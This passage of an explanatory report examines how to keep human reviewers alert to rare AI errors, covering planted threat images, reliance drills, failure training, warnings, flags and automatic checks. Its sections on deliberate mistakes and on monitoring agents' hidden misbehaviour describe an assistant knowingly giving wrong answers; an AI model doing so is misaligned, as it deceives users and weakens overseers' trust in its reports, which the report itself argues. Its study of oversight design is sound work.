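The paradox disappears completely only in the last column, but it is already too weak to matter much in the third. *The Institutional Window* argues that *w* is close to zero, because wrong AI suggestions badly misled inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But that experiment measured how far people follow bad advice, not what they learn from checking good advice. The value of *w* probably depends on how people check. A radiologist who studies a scan before seeing the AI's opinion practises the whole skill, whether or not the AI is right, while one who glances at the AI's opinion and agrees practises very little.

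Park and colleagues assume the opposite in their model, where people learn from all the work they still do themselves. The amount of practice people need then doesn't depend directly on how often the AI fails. Failures still help because they force people to practise, and in the simulations periodic failures left people 2.7 times as capable. The model also predicts that skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human ability. There is little evidence for such precise numbers, because the researchers estimated how fast people forget from a single observed decline in each field, including the Polish one, which they treated as an effect of AI.

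Even if a worker loses all skill, the number of failures that end badly may not rise. As with the clerk's payments, if failures become ten times rarer, that number rises only if the worker used to rescue more than 90% of them. The model covers only failures that somebody has already noticed. A worker who must also spot the failure needs vigilance as well as skill.

Employers may have little reason to pay for the extra practice. In the simplest version of Singh and colleagues' model, where workers can't move to another firm, an employer involves workers less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them less often.

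## What helps users catch rare AI failures, and at what cost?

An employer who wants reviewers to stay alert and in practice can deliberately add errors like those a reliable assistant no longer makes. Airports already do something similar with the people who search X-ray images of luggage.

### Planted errors

Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener must examine the bag again without the added item. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The system also records how many planted items each screener catches.

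In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The machines added an image of an item to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more planted items were also better at catching real ones that testers tried to smuggle past them, so the scores are a useful measure of detection ability. But screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the planted ones, so the scores overstate how well they detect real items.

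The study had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show that planting them makes screeners better. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners saw nearly 700 planted images a year, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 each, and may have recognised some of them. The images can also look wrong, so screeners could end up looking for bad editing instead of threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 screeners rate a sample of the images. They judged that about a third had a visible fault or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

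Screeners who have only ever seen planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the suspicious item in it was not planted. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the surprise tests with real items. Someone also has to use the scores, and in 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that airports had not been sending all their results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training.

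*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that planted cases change what people catch. The 290 participants sorted pictures of white blood cells on a commercial platform, competing for prize money. A fifth of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. One image in three was a planted test image, and participants learned whether they had judged it correctly. Cancerous cells made up a fifth of the test images for some participants and half for others.

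With the lower share, participants missed more than a third of the cancerous cells among the images that needed labels. With the higher share, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A third of everyone's work also went on images with known answers. The test images showed the same thing people were looking for in the rest. An employer who plants misspelt names can't expect the same benefit for forged invoices, since practice with one letter didn't help with another in the probe experiments. A target that appears in a fifth of images is also far more common than a severe error by a good assistant.

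*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same idea for AI assistants. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into an assistant's output and checks whether the user rejects it. In the paper's example, an assistant drafts doctors' replies to patients, and the drill adds a small but medically important error to about one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks the email and tells the doctor what happened. Repeated failures could lead to training.

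Drills could make staff anxious, teach them to distrust good advice, or drive them to unmonitored AI tools. Hunter and colleagues recommend talking to users after each drill, letting doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and never running them on live systems where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as nuclear command. They outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but have not run it, so it is unknown whether drills reduce missed errors.

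At one drill per thousand emails, a doctor who sends twenty emails a day would also see only about five drills a year. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 planted images per screener for even a first indication of which screeners were better. This doctor would take twenty years to see that many drills. At that rate, drills can measure a hospital's overall catch rate but not an individual doctor's, and they would do little to make errors feel common.

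More frequent drills would also let an employer who rewards people for catching planted errors decide how often careful checking earns a reward. Rewarding accuracy instead gets more expensive as an assistant improves.

Gan and Gan caution that the results of tests with planted errors apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. They add that the employer has to count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

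### Training with failures

Users can also experience an aid's failures in training, where they do no damage. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training.

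Later, the aid missed a fault without warning. Of the students who had only heard that this could happen, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced it in training. By the second missed alarm, the groups were about equal. The first group had learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but that is too late if the first real failure causes serious harm.

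The training did not help students catch a different kind of failure. When the aid raised an alarm at the end but gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Both groups had been checking about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis. A fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had looked at every relevant reading. In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded.

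This suggests that people training to use AI assistants need to see invented facts, missing facts and wrong calculations, because experience with one type of error may not prepare them for the others. However, the groups were tiny and were tested within hours. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers, a single correct task seemed to undo the effect of seeing a failure, so training may need to be repeated regularly.

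Some industries require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Every operator also takes an annual test. An employer could similarly require people to do a minimum amount of checking without AI and test them on cases with known answers, though that part of the work would take as long as it did before AI.

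### Answering first, and being warned

People who reach their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two and look again if they differ. They also keep practicing the skill. But this gives up much of the time the AI would have saved, so it suits a radiologist judging a scan better than an analyst who would need ninety minutes to write a brief by hand. The analyst could still write down a rough expected figure before reading the AI's brief.

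Designs that make people think before they accept an answer seem to work, but people dislike them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI and explanations did not. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction will therefore tend to reject the most effective designs.

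Warnings are much less burdensome. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. One group got plain advice. For the other groups, the advice either came with a reminder to verify it, had uncertain words highlighted, or argued for an answer without stating it.

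The interventions made people less likely to follow bad advice, but only the plain reminder made them better at telling bad advice from good, and it did so on the logic questions but not on the jar task. No intervention significantly improved final accuracy. Participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment doesn't test whether answering first helps.

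Bo and colleagues gave wrong advice on the logic questions half the time and asked each person only four questions. If an assistant were 99% reliable, the extra answers people rejected by distrusting everything a little more would mostly be good ones. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a permanent reminder.

The wording of an AI's error rate can affect how often people follow its bad recommendations. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to sort tissue images in an invented medical task with the help of a biased AI. People who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed fewer bad ones than people who read that 80% were correct, though earlier studies by Kim and Song had found no difference between the two wordings. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute found that a general warning about errors and bias made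 people less likely to copy the AI's bias. But in a third experiment, people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

Telling people that an assistant is "wrong 1% of the time" might even reassure them. If it handles about 1,000 payments a month, "about ten of this month's payments will be wrong" describes the same error rate and gives the clerk a number to look for, though no experiment here tests that wording. A vague notice that AI can make mistakes probably adds little, because people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found high awareness of such mistakes, and many respondents reported checking for them.

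### Making errors cheaper to find

Employers can also make checking easier instead of asking people to try harder. If the payment software shows the invoice amount beside the amount to be paid, the clerk can compare them in seconds. Under the optimal-checking model, fewer errors should then go unnoticed.

Explanations help only if they make checking easier. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) seems to contradict the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A review by Fok and Weld, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses, offers a way to reconcile them. The review found that explanations rarely made a person and an AI together better than either alone, unless they helped the person verify the answer. For example, a clerk can check a payment more easily with a link to the right line of the invoice than with a fluent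 paragraph about why the payment is correct.

Software is well suited to checking because people can run it. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing the claims that would matter most if they were false, then attaching to each one a check that could disprove it. For a change to record permissions, the check could be a set of tests in which unauthorized users try to open the records. For a database change, it could be a rehearsal of both the change and its reversal.

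Easy checks can mislead too. Passed tests encourage quick approval, and tests that an AI wrote can repeat its misunderstanding of the task. Sources beside each statement don't reveal omissions. To find those, a reviewer needs a list of what the document should contain, preferably one that the assistant didn't write.

### What should the assistant flag?

An assistant could mark the parts of its work that are most likely to be wrong. A specific flag, such as "two invoices give different account numbers", shows a clerk where to look and why. Highlighting words to which the model gave a low probability is much less specific, and it had the least effect of the three interventions that Bo and colleagues tested. A word can have a low probability just because the same fact could be phrased in other ways. Flags also miss the errors an assistant makes with confidence, and users may assume that unflagged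 passages are correct.

Flags become less informative as an assistant improves. Suppose it flags 80% of its wrong payments and, by mistake, 5% of its correct ones.

| Per 1,000 payments | 10% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Correct payments flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

The assistant is just as accurate in the second column, but six out of seven of its flags are now false alarms. A clerk who learns this will start to dismiss them, which is why people come to ignore frequent warnings even when the warning system is no less accurate than before. To keep 64% of flags right, the assistant would have to flag only about 0.45% of correct payments, one-eleventh of the previous rate.

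Marking consequential steps avoids part of this problem. An assistant may not detect that a payment is wrong, but it can usually determine whether the bank could recall it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 payments are irreversible, and the month's one severe error is among them. If the software asks the clerk to confirm only those 20, one in 20 requests will involve a severe error, instead of one in 1,000.

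Some evidence supports concentrating human attention like this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports research by Kale and colleagues on detecting hidden misbehaviour by AI agents. Sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more of this misbehaviour than spreading oversight across every case, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Asking people about everything also seems to make them worse at catching problems, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

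The choice of question also matters. The clerk can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with one click, but has to open the invoice to type the last four digits of its account number. The request also has to come before the money leaves, with enough time to answer it. In a pathology study that Jarmak cites, time pressure made errors from following the AI more severe, though not more frequent.

For most work, the best design is probably to require confirmation for the few irreversible steps, show specific doubts beside the relevant passage without interrupting the user, and leave out general warnings. This depends on a correct list of irreversible steps. If the software wrongly treated payments as recallable by the bank, it would send a routine-looking payment to a fraudster's account without requiring confirmation.

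### Should an assistant make mistakes on purpose?

If errors keep people alert, an assistant could deliberately make a few harmless ones, or its developer could hold back a more accurate version. In the running example, the better assistant makes 10 errors a month, one of them severe, and the clerk catches 40%. If the assistant also inserted 90 minor errors, and these brought the clerk's catch rate back up to the old 95%, the clerk would be more likely to catch the severe one.

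| Per month | All escaped errors | Severe errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 6 | 0.6 |
| Added errors left in, clerk alert to everything | 5 | 0.05 |
| Added errors left in, clerk alert only to minor errors | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Drill (missed errors withdrawn), clerk alert to everything | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Drill (missed errors withdrawn), clerk alert only to minor errors | 1.1 | 0.6 |

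Under the most favourable assumption, inserting deliberate mistakes cuts the number of severe errors that get through by more than 90%. But evidence from probes and from training with failures suggests that alertness to one kind of error carries over poorly to others. If it doesn't carry over, the clerk has about 90 more errors to correct and misses just as many severe ones. If the clerk's catch rate recovered only to 80%, 20 errors would get through each month instead of 6.

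A drill is better than letting planted errors take effect, whatever one assumes about carry-over. The software has a record of each error it planted, so it can remove any that the clerk misses before the payment goes out. The clerk gets the same practice, and suppliers are still paid the correct amount.

Holding back a better model is worse in this respect, because nobody knows where the weaker model's extra errors are, so they can't be withdrawn. Some of those errors will also be severe. Holding back the better model can still be honest, however, if users know which version they have and the assistant still gives its best answer.

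Deliberate mistakes are dishonest. People ask an assistant a question to get the right answer, and an assistant that knowingly presents a wrong answer as right deceives them. Users who found out would have reason to doubt its correct answers too. The people most affected, such as a supplier or a patient, may not know an AI was involved.

A drill needn't deceive anyone in this way if users have agreed to take part. Airport screeners know that the machine will add threats to some bags, but not which ones. An employer can announce the drills, explain how it will use the results, keep only the timing secret and reveal each planted error straight afterwards. Hunter and colleagues describe planting the error either by editing the assistant's answer by hand or by instructing the model to mislead the user convincingly. Editing is slower, but it doesn't require an assistant that will deceive its user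 when told to.

### Safeguards that don't depend on attention

All of these remedies still need a person to notice something, but software can do much of the clerk's work. It can compare every payment with its invoice, reject an account number that doesn't match the one on file, and hold any amount far above the supplier's usual bill. It checks the thousandth payment as thoroughly as the first. Such rules catch only the problems somebody anticipated, and they must be updated when suppliers or formats change.

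A second AI can look for errors that are harder to write rules for. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers. AI models caught almost all of the first set, so the researchers made subtler errors, partly by deleting important information. This suggests that AI reviewers are already good at finding plain mistakes, the kind a tired person might miss, but the test doesn't count false alarms.

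AI reviewers have a similar vigilance problem. The one Lijo tested checked far less when told that errors were rare. But an employer can require an AI reviewer to check every line regardless of the assistant's record, which people find hard to do for long. Even a single lookup caught a third of the planted errors in Lijo's test, partly because the reviewer picked the line with the error about twice as often as chance would.

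A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors get past both when the misses are independent, but 20% do when both checks miss the same errors. Gan and Gan point out that two models that rely on the same wrong reference document will probably make the same mistake.

Adding people can fail for the same reason. When only 10% of cells were cancerous, the students whose data Epping and colleagues reanalysed missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Correcting afterwards for people's reluctance to report cancer worked better. Some participants on the commercial platform gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers averaged these and used the test images to make the correction. The corrected averages missed about 9% of the cancerous cells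 and had a false alarm rate of about 3%, though the participants themselves were no more vigilant.

Good automatic checks can also leave people less able to take over. Gan and Gan give a numerical illustration with invented inputs. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but its staff get out of practice, and it detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a much weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The excellent checker would still have to be out of action nearly a fifth of the time before the weaker one caught more errors overall.

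The gap matters most for errors that an organisation must not miss even once. To cover an outage, it can keep a second checker that doesn't depend on the first, or delay decisions until the first is back. Staff can also flag more doubtful cases, which in the same illustration raises detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% but increases false alarms from 5% to 20%.

Making actions reversible helps with errors that nobody catches beforehand. A two-day hold on large payments gives a supplier or a bank time to object. Keeping deleted files for a month, or trying a software change on 1% of customers first, also leaves time to correct a mistake. These measures can turn a severe error into a minor one, but they add delay or require storage. They don't help if nobody notices the error until the hold, retention period or trial has ended.

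### When to remove the reviewer

A human reviewer can make results worse, as the recruiters did with the 85% accurate AI. If the clerk catches 4 of the 10 wrong payments but also wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct ones, about 16 wrong payments go out instead of 10.

Severe errors can reverse that conclusion. If the clerk also stops 40% of severe errors, the review prevents 0.4 severe errors a month but adds about 6 minor ones. Leaving wages aside, the review is then worthwhile if a severe error costs more than about 16 times as much as a minor one. The clerk could instead check the 20 irreversible payments properly and leave the other 980 to the automatic rules.

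Removing the reviewer is better when errors are easy to reverse, automatic checks catch at least as many errors as the reviewer does, and the reviewer makes good work worse or approves it without reading. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" also does harm, because managers may count on a safeguard that doesn't exist and blame the reviewer when an error gets through.

The employer still has to know how often the assistant is wrong. Somebody should thoroughly audit a random sample of the unreviewed payments and bring the reviewer back if the error rate rises. Auditing a sample takes far less attention than checking every payment.
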